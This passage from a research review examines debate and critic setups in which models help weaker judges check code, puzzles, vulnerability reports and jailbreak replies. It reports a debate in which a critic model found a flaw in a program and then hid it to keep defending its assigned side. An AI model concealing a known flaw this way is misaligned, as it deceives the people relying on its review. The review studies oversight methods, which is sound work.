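| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | +18.5 | +35.0 | −1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 | +20.5 | −12.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 | −8.5 | −33.3 |
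| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 | −1.6 | −4.5 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | +2.3 | +0.6 | −3.4 |

Three of the five pairs gained. The sizes of the gains for Gemini and Claude are uncertain because there were only 120 puzzles, and the 95% intervals for debate against consultancy run from about 6 to 23 points and 6 to 26 points. The two null results are more certain because the samples were large enough that a gain of more than 3 to 5 points is unlikely.

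The macro-F1 gains are similar across the three successful pairs, but the judges improved in different ways. The larger Qwen pair's judge caught only about 36% of the wrong programs on its own and about 70% after reading the critic's review, with slightly fewer false alarms. This is the clearest case in the experiment of a critic exposing flaws that the judge had missed alone.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the opposite problem. By itself it rejected about a third of the correct grids, but with the review it rejected almost none. It also accepted somewhat more of the wrong grids, which lowered its recall, so the critic helped this judge only by removing false alarms. Gemini 3 Flash improved on both measures.

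Elasky and colleagues instead emphasise the share of answers that were wrong but accepted by the judge. In the three successful pairs, this share was 7.3 to 10.0 points lower with debate than with consultancy. Because it is a share of all answers, not just the wrong ones, the effect on recall is larger. For the Qwen pair, about a quarter of the programs were wrong, so the 7.3-point fall means that recall rose from roughly 40% to 67%.

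But consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat, because an uncontested defence can mislead the judge. Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly accepted 16.0% of all answers when it worked alone, 27.7% after hearing only the proposer's defence, and 18.5% after a full debate. Debate undid most of that increase, but the judge still accepted slightly fewer wrong grids when it heard no arguments at all.

### A better judge, a simpler prompt and no rebuttals

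Elasky and colleagues then kept the Qwen debates fixed and varied the judge. They replaced Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had written the answers and reviews. They also tried a simpler prompt that left out four passages telling the judge how to verify, when to be suspicious and what standard of proof to apply. The table shows macro-F1 in each case.

| Judge and prompt | Lone judge | Consultancy | Opening-only debate | Full debate |
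|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original prompt | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| 35B, simpler prompt | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| 122B, original prompt | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| 122B, simpler prompt | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 |

The simpler prompt and the larger judge improve the results without a critic but hardly change the results with one. The simpler prompt reduces debate's advantage over consultancy from 14.0 points to 7.3, and Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable estimate for this pair. The advantage falls to 3.3 points with the larger judge, and to a statistically insignificant 1.9 with both changes. Upgrading the judge without adding a critic produced about three quarters of the gain that the critic had produced. Giving the upgraded judge the critic's review still added about 5 points.

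The original prompt probably hurt the smaller judge's performance in more than one way. Elasky and colleagues blame its requirement for an independent counterexample, which seemed to encourage the judge to make up bugs in correct programs. The judge did make up some bugs, but most of its errors were accepting wrong programs. The prompt also instructed it to reject a program only with a concrete failing input, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. Those instructions would lead a weak judge to accept wrong programs unless a critic gave it a counterexample.

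The simpler prompt, however, lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in all four formats, partly because that judge began to return verdicts the software couldn't read. Debate did not help the gpt-oss pair under either prompt.

More one-sided argument did not provide the benefit that a critic did. Elasky and colleagues ran the two Qwen pairs with two independent consultants, each defending its own answer, to match the cost of a second debater. The larger pair's score didn't change significantly, and the smaller pair's fell by 5.6 points. They did not test the other obvious use of the same money, which is to have several lone judges vote.

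Rebuttals added cost but little benefit. In the three pairs that gained, full debate and opening-only debate led to the same verdict on 94% to 99% of tasks. For the larger Qwen pair, the estimated cost per task was 1.6 cents for a lone judge, 2.1 cents with the critic's review and 5.9 cents for a full debate. Rebuttals swayed only the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, turning 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, with no overall improvement. The experiment did not train debaters, so it does not settle whether rebuttals would be useful for that purpose.

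### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairs to the two conditions mentioned earlier, that the critic classifies answers better than the judge does alone and that the judge checks the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the three pairs that gained, and neither held in the other two.

A critic that is larger than the judge isn't necessarily a better classifier. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic had 120 billion parameters and the judge had 20 billion, yet the critic wrongly endorsed 17.3% of all answers, compared with 13.0% for the judge alone. Following the critic would therefore make the judge miss more errors. In the larger Qwen pair, the critic wrongly endorsed 7.2% and the judge alone 17.0%, so the critic had plenty of room to improve the judge's verdicts.

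Where the critic had an advantage, judges that saw its review scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1. The critic's ability therefore roughly capped the judges' scores in these tests, which also explains why changing the Qwen judge barely affected scores with a critic.

Adding a critic doesn't always help, even when models find checking easier than solving. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at judging solutions than at producing them, but some pairs gained nothing from the critic because the judge could already check solutions about as well as the critic could.

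To measure how often judges checked answers themselves, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of transcripts and answer a questionnaire about each. A judge counted as verifying if it did some checking of its own, such as tracing the program or building a counterexample. Among correct verdicts, judges in the three successful pairs verified 78% to 100% of the time in every format. The gpt-oss judge verified 82% of the time in consultancy but only 31% in debate. Qwen3-4B dropped from 67% in consultancy to 53% in debate, and to 25% when it saw only the critic's opening review. Having a second opinion apparently led these two judges to check less themselves.

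Still, five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Because the two conditions always held or failed together, the experiment can't show whether either would be enough by itself. The successful pairs were also the most capable ones, so some other ability could account for the difference. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal suggest labeling a small sample before using a critic on a new kind of task, testing whether the judge does better on it with the critic than alone, and then reading some transcripts to see whether the judge checks anything.

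If the proposer is as strong as the critic, a wider gap between critic and judge also makes flaws in the answers harder for the judge to see, so the first condition does not imply that a wider gap is always better. Joshua Engels and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), using four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a contest over backdoors hidden in code, and a war game. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest rate of successful oversight for a given gap in Elo, the rating system used in chess. In all four games, though, success became less likely as the supervised system grew stronger. A critic could still add more when the gap is wider, since a weak judge may gain more from help than a strong one and still miss more flaws.

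### What happened in two of the debates

Elasky and colleagues illustrate the two conditions with one debate that worked and one that failed, but the full transcripts they print do not match their summaries of either debate.

In the debate that worked, the task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total s. A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it. The total is smallest for a star, in which every other node hangs directly from the root. The root's subtree then has size n and the other n − 1 subtrees have size 1, for a total of 2n − 1. The proposer's program only ruled out totals below n, so given n = 3 and s = 3, it answered "Yes" and printed a star whose total is 5.

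On its own, the Qwen judge retraced the sample inputs and a trivial case, then accepted the program. After the debate, it tested n = 3, s = 3 and rejected the program. According to the summary, the critic had argued from the lower bound of 2n − 1, and the judge confirmed the argument.

In the transcript, however, the critic's official position was that the program was correct. Its review included an input on which the program fails, n = 2 and s = 2, and marked the program's "Yes" as right although the smallest possible total there is 3. The critic's first speech began with rough working, probably meant to stay hidden, in which it derived the 2n − 1 bound, concluded that the program might be wrong, and decided to keep defending it because its instructions were to "always represent your position as correct". The judge then found the counterexample, rejected the program and marked the critic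 wrong as well.

Something similar happens in the transcript of a successful puzzle debate between the Claude models. The critic noticed that the proposer had copied the input grid into a second corner of the output, but then dismissed its own objection and endorsed the answer, which had 165 wrong cells. The judge returned to the objection and rejected the answer.

In both cases, the critic's working was more useful to the judge than the critic's verdict, which supports showing judges the details of a review. The tree debate also exposed a fault in the design, because the critic found the flaw and then hid it since it wasn't allowed to change sides.

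The debate that failed was between the gpt-oss models. The task was to find the fewest points on an infinite grid that one must block so that no path of unit steps leads from a point within distance n of the origin to a point farther away. The program rounded n up to a power of two and multiplied the result by 4. A separate line printed 1 when n = 0. According to the published summary, the program has no such line, the critic correctly points out that the program fails at n = 0, and the judge imagines a special case to defend the program.

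But the program in the transcript does contain the line. The critic misread the code when it objected that the program multiplied n itself by 4 and printed 0 for n = 0. The judge was right to dismiss both objections.

The program was wrong for a reason that nobody raised. For n = 10 it prints 64, which the judge's table lists as correct, but 56 points are enough. They form a closed ring made up of the highest and lowest points within distance 10 in each of the 15 columns from −7 to 7, plus the leftmost and rightmost in each of the 13 rows from −6 to 6. The proposer had offered a false proof of the power-of-two formula, the critic cited that proof as sound, and the judge used the formula to work out its "expected" answers. The case is therefore a better example of all three roles making the same mistake than of a judge ignoring its critic.

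These discrepancies weaken the evidence about how judges behave, but they don't affect the macro-F1 results, which depend on hidden tests and exact grids. The verification rates came from reviews by Claude Opus that no person had spot-checked, and the summaries draw partly on the same reviews. A drop from 82% to 31% is probably too large to be a reviewer's error, but the exact rates are less reliable.

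### Invented flaws and faulty answer keys

Critics in this experiment missed flaws more often than they invented them. They objected to correct answers in 0.8% to 1.7% of all puzzle debates and 3.0% to 10.7% of programming debates. Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that several worked examples will expose a made-up puzzle rule, while a wrong trace of a program looks convincing to anyone who isn't running it. In one debate, the critic traced a correct program by hand, left out a line that updated a counter, and concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the trace.

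Judges can do this too. In another debate, both sides correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge rejected it for a supposed bug that the line just above rules out. Running the code would have settled both cases immediately.

The answer key can also be wrong. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, debate seemed to make the judge much worse. The judge accepted 90% of the wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when it worked alone. Elasky and colleagues attribute this to faulty tasks. One task asks for a series covering a range of dates and describes both ends as inclusive, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and when the judge accepted them, this was counted as missing flaws. An automated review later flagged problems in 57% of the tasks.

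They left mathematics out of the main experiment for a related reason. In trial debates, models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense. Scoring only the final answer would count a critic's correct objection to those steps as a false alarm.

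## Tests on vulnerable code: the mock court and its rivals

To test reviewers on real security flaws, researchers often use PrimeVul, a collection of C and C++ functions that Yangruibo Ding and colleagues published in 2024. Its paired test set contains 435 functions with publicly recorded vulnerabilities, each alongside the developers' fixed version. The two versions share at least 80% of their text. Researchers have tested VulTrial and most of its rivals on these pairs, several of them with the same model, GPT-4o.

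### Two versions, four outcomes

The reviewer judges one function at a time. For each pair, it can judge both versions correctly, call both vulnerable, call both safe, or call the flawed version safe and the fixed one vulnerable. The usual headline score is the share of pairs with both versions judged correctly. A reviewer that flags everything or nothing scores zero, and one that flips a coin for each function scores 25% on average.

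The test is hard because fixes often leave the dangerous line unchanged. Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026), in *SBVUL*, identified the exploitable statements in 200 of the vulnerable functions and checked them by hand. In 113 of the functions, the fix changed none of those statements, and typically added a check before them. A reviewer that reacts to a risky-looking memory copy will therefore flag both the vulnerable and the fixed version.

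The labels are not perfect either. A fixed function may contain another flaw, and a reviewer that finds it is counted as raising a false alarm. Pinzger and colleagues also replaced four pairs because the "vulnerable" function contained no exploitable statement. It was missing a step, and the omission caused damage only in other functions.

### From accusation to verdict

VulTrial's four agents work in the order shown in the TensorFlow example. The security researcher is told to list every potential vulnerability, with a reason and a likely impact for each, and with GPT-4o it lists about four per function. The code author must either refute each claim or offer a "mitigation", which concedes the problem and proposes a fix. Although it is told to use a confident, authoritative tone, it concedes about two claims for every one it refutes. After the moderator's summary, the review board rules on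 each claim, rates its severity and recommends an action.

Widyasari and colleagues then count the function as vulnerable if the board finds at least one claim that is valid, of high severity and in need of an immediate fix.

GPTLens, a 2023 system, uses two auditors and a critic, with no defender or separate board. Its designers built it for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, and Widyasari and colleagues adapted its prompts to ordinary code. Each auditor lists up to three flaws, and the critic decides the verdict by scoring every flaw for correctness, severity and profitability. Correctness makes up half of the final score and the other two a quarter each. A final score of 5 or more out of 9 means "vulnerable".

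The critic is prompted to be harsh, yet its median final score with GPT-4o was 6.75. The scoring formula may be part of the reason. A claim that scores only 2 for correctness still reaches 5 overall if it scores 8 for both severity and profitability, so an alarming claim can get through despite a low correctness score.

### What "102% better" hides

With GPT-4o, the lone judge got both versions right in 9.20% of pairs, GPTLens in 10.11% and VulTrial in 18.62%. Widyasari and colleagues correctly report that VulTrial's figure is 102% higher than the lone judge's, but the comparison changes when the other three outcomes are included.

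A reviewer's recall is the share of pairs it gets right plus the share where it flags both versions, since those are the pairs where it flags the vulnerable version. Its false alarm rate is the share where it flags both plus the share it reverses, since those are the pairs where it flags the fixed version. Subtracting the false alarm rate from recall cancels the "both vulnerable" share and leaves "both right" minus "reversed".

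| Reviewer (GPT-4o) | Both right | Both vulnerable | Both safe | Reversed | Recall | False alarm rate | Recall minus false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Lone judge | 9.2% | 9.9% | 74.3% | 6.7% | 19.1% | 16.6% | 2.5 points |
| GPTLens | 10.1% | 55.4% | 28.0% | 6.4% | 65.5% | 61.8% | 3.7 points |
| VulTrial | 18.6% | 41.1% | 28.7% | 11.5% | 59.8% | 52.6% | 7.1 points |

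VulTrial catches three times as many flaws as the lone judge, but it also raises three times as many false alarms. Most of the change comes from flagging code more often. The gap between recall and the false alarm rate grows from 2.5 points to 7.1, but accuracy rises only from 51.3% to 53.6%.

Even this smaller gain is uncertain. With 435 pairs, the 95% margin is about ±5 points on VulTrial's gap and about ±4 on the lone judge's. VulTrial is very probably better than chance, but it is less clear that it discriminates better than the lone judge, since the 4.6-point improvement has a margin of roughly ±6, assuming the two sets of verdicts are independent.

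Precision is lower still where flaws are rare, as they are in real software. Only about 3% of functions in PrimeVul's full test set are vulnerable. At that rate, both the lone judge and VulTrial would have a precision of about 3.4%, hardly better than picking functions at random. This estimate is too low for ordinary code, because it is based on freshly fixed functions, which are about the hardest sound functions to clear. But it shows that the two reviewers differ little except in how many alarms they raise.

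The "both right" score also rewards inconsistency. A reviewer that correctly tells the two versions apart in 10% of pairs and gives both versions the same verdict in the rest scores 10%, while the coin scores 25%. Any change that makes verdicts on near-identical functions more erratic tends to raise the number of pairs with both right, along with the number reversed.

Reversed pairs undercut the claim by Widyasari and colleagues that VulTrial on the cheaper GPT-3.5 performs better than a lone GPT-4o for less money. The GPT-3.5 court got 15.63% of pairs right, compared with 9.20% for the lone GPT-4o, and the whole test cost $7.46 instead of $8.10. But it also reversed 14.25% of pairs, so its recall exceeded its false alarm rate by only 1.4 points, a smaller margin than the lone GPT-4o's.

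### What each role contributes

Widyasari and colleagues improved VulTrial by training its moderator on examples from 50 pairs, then removed agents from that version one or two at a time. They also tried extra rounds of argument.

| Version of VulTrial | Both right | Recall | False alarm rate | Recall minus false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four agents, one round | 22.1% | 57.5% | 47.1% | 10.3 points |
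| No code author | 14.5% | 78.2% | 73.6% | 4.6 points |
| No code author or moderator | 14.5% | 76.3% | 71.0% | 5.3 points |
| No moderator | 7.4% | 15.9% | 14.9% | 0.9 points |
| No moderator or review board | 2.1% | 95.6% | 96.8% | −1.1 points |
| All four agents, two rounds | 20.0% | 59.8% | 52.0% | 7.8 points |
| All four agents, three rounds | 18.6% | 63.2% | 56.1% | 7.1 points |

The code author, who acts as the defender, filters out some alarms. Removing it raises recall from 57% to 78% and false alarms from 47% to 74%, so adding it keeps about 74% of the correct alarms and 64% of the false ones. This filter is much weaker than the hypothetical one in the theory section, which kept 90% of the correct alarms and 30% of the false ones.

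The version with only the researcher and the board contains no trained agent, so the fair comparison is with the untrained VulTrial. Adding the code author and moderator to that pair cut recall from 76% to 60% and the false alarm rate from 71% to 53%. The gap between recall and the false alarm rate grew from 5.3 points to 7.1, a change well inside the margin of error.

A defender can also refute too many claims. Widyasari and colleagues tried training the code author instead of the moderator. Before training, the code author conceded two claims for every one it refuted, but afterwards it refuted four for every one it conceded. Recall fell to 21% and false alarms to 16%, nearly the same as with a lone judge.

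Removing the moderator appears to eliminate the whole benefit, since the share of pairs with both right drops to 7.4%. Widyasari and colleagues conclude that its summaries are critical to the board. That would be surprising, because the moderator adds no arguments of its own and only condenses ones the board can read in full. All four published percentages for this version also match, to two decimal places, those for a version in which the researcher, code author and moderator had all been trained, so one row is probably a copying error. The gain from training the moderator is better evidence of its value. Training raised the share with both right from 18.6% to 22.1% and made the moderator's summaries about 16% shorter.

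Extra rounds lowered the score because they made the court more likely to convict. The two sides moved toward agreement without any new evidence. The researcher dropped many of the claims that the code author had disputed, and the code author conceded more of what remained, averaging 1.7 concessions per refutation in the first round and 3 in the third.

### A better prompt for the lone judge

The lone judge in these comparisons used a step-by-step prompt from the PrimeVul paper. It labeled both versions safe in 74% of pairs, so almost any change that made it flag more code as vulnerable would have improved its score.

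*MetaVul* (Ceka, Garg and colleagues, including Widyasari, 2026) tested how much a better prompt could improve detection without a second agent. The starting prompt has the model organise its reasoning around the program's sequences, branches and loops. A model then rewrote the script containing that prompt in up to 15 rounds, using the script's results on 202 labelled pairs from other datasets. The detector remained a single agent that saw one function and had no tools.

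| System on GPT-4o | Pairs with both right, of 435 | Recall | False alarm rate | Recall minus false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone judge, PrimeVul prompt | 40 | 19% | 17% | 2.5 points |
| Lone judge, structured prompt | 74 | 58% | 54% | 4.1 points |
| VulTrial | 81 | 60% | 53% | 7.1 points |
| VulTrial, trained moderator | 96 | 57% | 47% | 10.3 points |
| Lone judge, optimised prompt | 103 | 43% | 33% | 9.7 points |

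The structured prompt alone accounts for most of VulTrial's advantage in getting both answers in a pair right. With that prompt, the lone judge has nearly the same recall and false alarm rate as the court. When both have some labelled examples to learn from, they perform equally well. Running VulTrial on the test cost about $32, four times as much as the original lone judge.

The optimised figure is slightly inflated because Ceka and colleagues tested several rewritten scripts on GPT-4o and used the most accurate one in their main comparison. On the 430 pairs that did not overlap with their training data, GPT-4o got between 79 and 101 right, depending on the script, so even the worst script roughly matched VulTrial.

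### Naming the right flaw

All these scores give full credit for a correct label, even if the reviewer flagged the function for a flaw that isn't there. Li and colleagues, who built MAVUL, applied a stricter rule to 200 pairs from a related dataset. They counted an alarm on the vulnerable version only if it named the recorded flaw, and they counted an alarm on the fixed version as false only if it named the flaw that the developers had fixed.

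Under this rule, the share of pairs in which VulTrial judged both functions correctly fell from 22.0% to 8.0%, and MAVUL's share fell from 24.0% to 17.5%. Much of VulTrial's apparent success had therefore come from flagging the vulnerable function for the wrong reason. GPTLens's share rose from 6.0% to 13.5%, because many of its alarms on fixed functions were about something other than the original flaw and no longer counted as errors.

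MAVUL's architect is a neutral critic. Li and colleagues chose this design because they found that an opposing architect would quibble over details of the reasoning even when it agreed with the verdict. Removing the architect cut the share with both right from 17.5% to 3.5%. Keeping the architect but preventing the analyst from looking up other functions cut the share to 9.0%.

More rounds also seemed to help MAVUL. The share of pairs in which it judged both functions correctly rose from 3.5% after one round to 10.0% and then 17.5%. But under the derivation used for VulTrial, false alarms rose from 15.5% to 39% as recall rose from 3.5% to 23%. By this measure, MAVUL reported the recorded flaw more often in functions where developers had already fixed it than in functions that still had it.

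That is hard to believe, and the lone judge's results are even stranger. It supposedly named the flaw in 9% of vulnerable functions and 74.5% of their fixed counterparts, although the two are nearly identical. A GPT-4o agent scored the answers. Li and colleagues checked its scoring by hand on 50 pairs and put its accuracy above 95%, but an error in how it scored fixed functions seems more likely than a judge that names flaws far more often after they have been fixed. The drop in VulTrial's score is more believable than any ranking based on these figures.

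### Checking claims against the rest of the program

VulTrial's agents argue about a single function without seeing the code that calls it, so they have to guess whether, for example, a caller has already checked the length of an input. Two later systems fetch the surrounding code.

*VulAgent* starts with several agents that each search for one kind of flaw, such as memory or file permission errors. For each suspected flaw, another agent writes down the conditions under which it would occur and the path an attacker's input would take. Validators then look for code that rules out a condition or blocks the path. With GPT-4o, VulAgent got 26.7% of PrimeVul pairs right. Its recall was 53% and its false alarm rate was 37%. The gap between the two rates was 16.6 points, compared with 7.1 for VulTrial, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

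A second experiment from the same paper gave less favourable results for multi-agent designs. It used 83 pairs from another dataset, SVEN, and gave every system the surrounding code and the type of flaw to look for, so the systems only had to check for a named flaw. A single direct judgement got 36% of pairs right, compared with 25% for VulTrial's debate and 24% for VulAgent's validators. Recall exceeded the false-alarm rate by 24 percentage points for the direct judgement, 18 for the debate and 23 for the validators.

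With so few pairs, the three setups could easily be equal. The extra agents clearly cut false alarms, from 49% to 40% with the debate and 20% with the validators, but detection of real flaws fell at a similar rate. On the same dataset, a single GPT-4o that was not told the type of flaw flagged nearly everything and could not tell the versions apart. Giving the model the type of flaw and the surrounding code helped far more than adding a debate.

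*AEGIS* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, run on DeepSeek-V3.1, in which one agent marks suspicious lines and another traces their variables through the rest of the program. A verifier must then cite line numbers from the trace to argue first that an attacker could exploit the line and then that the code is safe. It then gives a verdict, which an auditor can overturn by identifying a specific flaw in the reasoning.

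In one case, a function wrote a command into a fixed-size buffer. The verifier classified the function as vulnerable because the text might be too long. The auditor correctly overturned the verdict because the writing routine received the buffer's size as a limit, and nothing in the trace showed the routine exceeding it.

AEGIS got 122 pairs right, or 28%, with a recall of 50% and a false alarm rate of 37%. Fang and colleagues call it the first system to pass 100 pairs, but they overlook VulAgent, which got 116. The two systems' main results come from different models, and Fang and colleagues do not report how DeepSeek-V3.1 does alone, so how much of AEGIS's score comes from the roles is unknown.

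When AEGIS was run without its two opposed arguments, recall fell to 19% and false alarms to 13%, and the gap between them shrank from 13.6 points to 6.0. The auditor had only loose, one-sided reasoning to review and rejected most of it, including the correct findings. Without the auditor, recall rose to 69% and false alarms to 61%, a gap of 8.0 points. The 7.6-point loss from removing the opposed arguments is the best evidence from PrimeVul that such arguments improve discrimination and don't just shift the threshold, though its margin of error is about 7 points. It also supports having one agent argue both sides, which takes less compute than a mock court.

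The auditor overturned 186 verdicts, nearly all of them from "vulnerable" to "safe", and was right 105 times and wrong 81 times. The errors clustered in out-of-bounds reads and writes and in missing checks for null pointers. The evidence for such flaws is that a check is missing, but a trace shows only code that exists, and the auditor tended to dismiss the argument as speculation. It is therefore most likely to reject flaws like the missing bounds check in `cdf_read_short_sector`.

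The number of suspicious lines AEGIS investigates strongly affects its headline score but barely changes how well it tells vulnerable code from safe code. With one line per function, recall was 37.5% and the false alarm rate was 25.1%. With ten, they were 74.9% and 62.8%. The gap between the two rates stayed at about 12 points, while the cost per function rose from 5 cents to 36. The published score of 122 pairs came from investigating two lines, the best of ten settings that Fang and colleagues tried on the test pairs themselves.

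### What newer models score

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a more recent model does better as a lone judge. Walker (2026), in *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection*, ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on all 435 pairs for ZeroPath, a company that sells security tools and has an interest in showing that a bare model is not enough. Opus 4.6 got 13.6% of pairs right when asked only to list flaws, 20.1% when it had to justify each flaw at length, and 23.2% when it also had to submit its findings to a second "verification" agent.

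Here too the headline score is misleading. The table uses the median of three runs, so the last column is approximate.

| Opus 4.6 set-up | Both right | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of flaws | 13.6% | 63.4% | 52.4% | 11.0 points |
| With long justifications | 20.1% | 54.6% | 37.7% | 16.9 points |
| With justifications and a verifier | 23.2% | 57.2% | 43.2% | 14.0 points |

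Making one model justify its claims widened the gap by about 6 points. The verifier raised the "both right" score but narrowed the gap, because it led to more alarms on fixed code. It also made the verdicts less stable. Opus 4.6 with long justifications got 64 pairs right in all three runs and 117 in at least one. With the verifier, those numbers were 49 and 175. We would expect this pattern when a second agent adds randomness that raises the score.

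Ceka and colleagues provide evidence beyond the ZeroPath figures. Using a prompt developed on Opus 4.6, they raised the score of a lone Claude Opus 5 by 14.7 points, to 1.7 times its original level. This implies a rise from about 21% of pairs to about 36%, more than AEGIS or VulAgent achieved with older models and many more calls.

Phoenix, a system with divided roles, has a published score of 64.4%, but it derives its rules for safe behaviour from both versions of the function and the official description of the flaw, which reveal the answer. Among divided-role systems without such help, the highest score Pinzger and colleagues report is 42.0%, for their own system, SBVUL, running on Claude Opus 5.5. In SBVUL, one agent searches the function and its surrounding code for exploitable statements. A second agent examines each candidate and must find evidence in the code before confirming it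 or ruling it out. They tested SBVUL on 200 pairs but did not test Opus 5.5 alone, so the second agent's contribution is unknown.

Across the four models tested, the first agent found a truly exploitable statement in 56% to 77% of vulnerable functions. The second agent confirmed such a statement, with an acceptable explanation, in 26% to 73%. At least one model therefore lost real findings at the checking stage in 30% or more of the vulnerable functions. After checking, the systems still flagged 23% to 61% of the fixed functions.

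*TREAT* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 working alone scored 90.8% on the paired test, far higher than the other published results. In the same evaluation, no model exceeded 69.5% accuracy on single PrimeVul functions. An easier set-up, such as showing the model both versions together, might explain the difference, but the 90.8% figure is not a safe basis for comparison.

Elaborate systems can also lose their advantage on a new model. Lbath and Amini (2026), in *REVA*, reran VulAgent on three open models from 2026 and measured accuracies of 52% to 55%, below the 58% published for GPT-4o. Processing 1,000 functions cost between $63 and $307. They also could not reproduce the published score of 33.8% of pairs for *VulTriage* (2026), which gives GPT-4o extra information about the program's structure and known types of flaw. On the newer models, VulTriage scored 14% to 26%.

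Lbath and Amini's own detector, which uses no debate or written verdict, feeds the function to a language model. A small classifier, trained on several thousand labelled pairs, then uses the model's internal activity to predict whether the function is vulnerable. The detector reached 59% to 60% accuracy for about a dollar per 1,000 functions. When Lbath and Amini asked one of the same models for a plain yes or no on the same input, its accuracy on their validation pairs was no better than chance. As with the summaries that Saunders and colleagues studied, the model seemed to contain more information about the flaw than its answer revealed.

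## Tests on harmful outputs: critic, defender and judge

Researchers can check a reviewer's verdict on a vulnerable function against the developers' fix. They have no such record for a chatbot's reply to a dangerous request, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the reply is harmful. Safety testers send chatbots thousands of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and usually have another model decide which ones worked.

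Surface cues are a poor guide to whether a reply is harmful. A reply can open with "Sure, here is a tutorial" and contain nothing useful, or it can avoid every forbidden word and still help someone do harm. In *RADAR*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe a user who asks how to make a "magic water" that lets people "see their ancestors". The chatbot mentions a ritual drink called "prophet's tea" and recommends reading about herbalism. One of RADAR's agents called the reply safe because it broke no explicit rule. Another called it unsafe because "magic water" is a common euphemism for illegal drugs. After some argument, both agreed that it was unsafe.

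### From reply to risk score

Lin and colleagues built their critic-defender system, the Multi-Agent Judge, to settle such cases with small, cheap models. It handles each reply in five steps:

1. **Refusal screen.** Any reply under 20 characters gets the lowest risk score, 1. Short replies with words such as "sorry" or "cannot" also count as safe. A model then looks for other clear refusals, so that the agents don't waste a debate on them.
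2. **Five safety aspects.** A model picks the five aspects of safety that matter most for this request. The critic, defender and judge all use the same five.
3. **Clean-up.** The system deletes text that the reply merely copied from the request, along with gibberish and formatting debris left over from the jailbreak.
4. **Debate.** The critic names possible violations and proposes a risk level. The defender offers innocent readings, context or counter-evidence, and proposes its own level. They stop after three rounds, or earlier if they propose the same level, reach an immediate verdict or produce a turn at least 85% similar to an earlier one.
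5. **Score.** The judge reads the exchange and rates the reply from 1 (irrelevant or a refusal) to 10 (direct, detailed help with something dangerous). The yes-or-no verdict follows from that score.

The shared aspects keep small models on topic, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that agents using them may overlook a new kind of harm outside all five aspects.

### How people labelled the replies

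Lin and colleagues tested the system on HAJailBench, their benchmark of 11,100 replies to requests based on 100 harmful goals. The requests used 12 attack methods, and the replies came from 11 target models, ranging from a small Llama to GPT-5. Covering every combination of goal, method and model would have taken 13,200 replies.

One annotator scored each reply from 1 to 10, judging the danger of the reply, not of the request. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model scored it too. If the three scores spanned more than two points, two more annotators scored the reply without seeing the models' scores. The final label came from the band that most of the human scores fell into: safe (1 to 4), suspicious (5 to 6) or unsafe (7 to 10). If the three annotators chose three different bands, the reply got a 5 or a 6.

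This procedure saves labour but probably inflates the score of GPT-4o, which is also the strongest single judge in the experiment. An annotator's mistake is rechecked only when a model disagrees with it. If both models make the same mistake as the annotator, the wrong label stands and GPT-4o's matching answer counts as correct.

### What the debate adds

Lin and colleagues measured agreement with the human labels with Cohen's kappa. Most rows below use the same small model, Qwen3-14B. Costs are based on mid-2025 prices.

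| Judge | Kappa | Cost per 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, bare | 0.52 | $0.60 |
| With screen, aspects and clean-up, no debate | 0.57 | $1.24 |
| One round of debate | 0.70 | $2.87 |
| Two rounds | 0.71 | $3.60 |
| Three rounds | 0.73 | $4.13 |
| Four rounds | 0.73 | $4.36 |
| Five rounds | 0.72 | $4.66 |
| Three rounds, no shared aspects | 0.72 | $3.84 |
| JailJudge on Qwen3-14B | 0.55 | $4.30 |
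| Lone GPT-4o | 0.76 | $9.03 |

Debate raised kappa from 0.57 to 0.73, and the first round alone brought about three quarters of that gain for a little over half of the extra cost. Lin and colleagues recommend three rounds and attribute the decline in later rounds to noise and accumulated errors. But the decline is only about 0.01, roughly what chance could produce with 11,100 replies. The replies are also not fully independent, because they share 100 goals. Chance could also explain the small loss from dropping the five aspects.

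Extra computing alone doesn't seem to explain the result. JailJudge, an earlier system that pools several judges, used slightly more computing than three rounds of debate on the same model and did no better than a single prepared judge. The debate also beat JailJudge by 0.09 to 0.13 on three smaller or older Qwen models, and scored 0.68 to JailJudge's 0.60 on data from JailJudge's designers. Lin and colleagues did not test a simple vote among several copies of their prepared judge, which would have been the closest comparison.

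They showed that debate can help a small model perform almost as well as GPT-4o for 46% of the price, but they did not give GPT-4o its own critic and defender. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a stronger judge gained less from a critic, so the 0.16 gain may not carry over to a better model.

### What kappa leaves out

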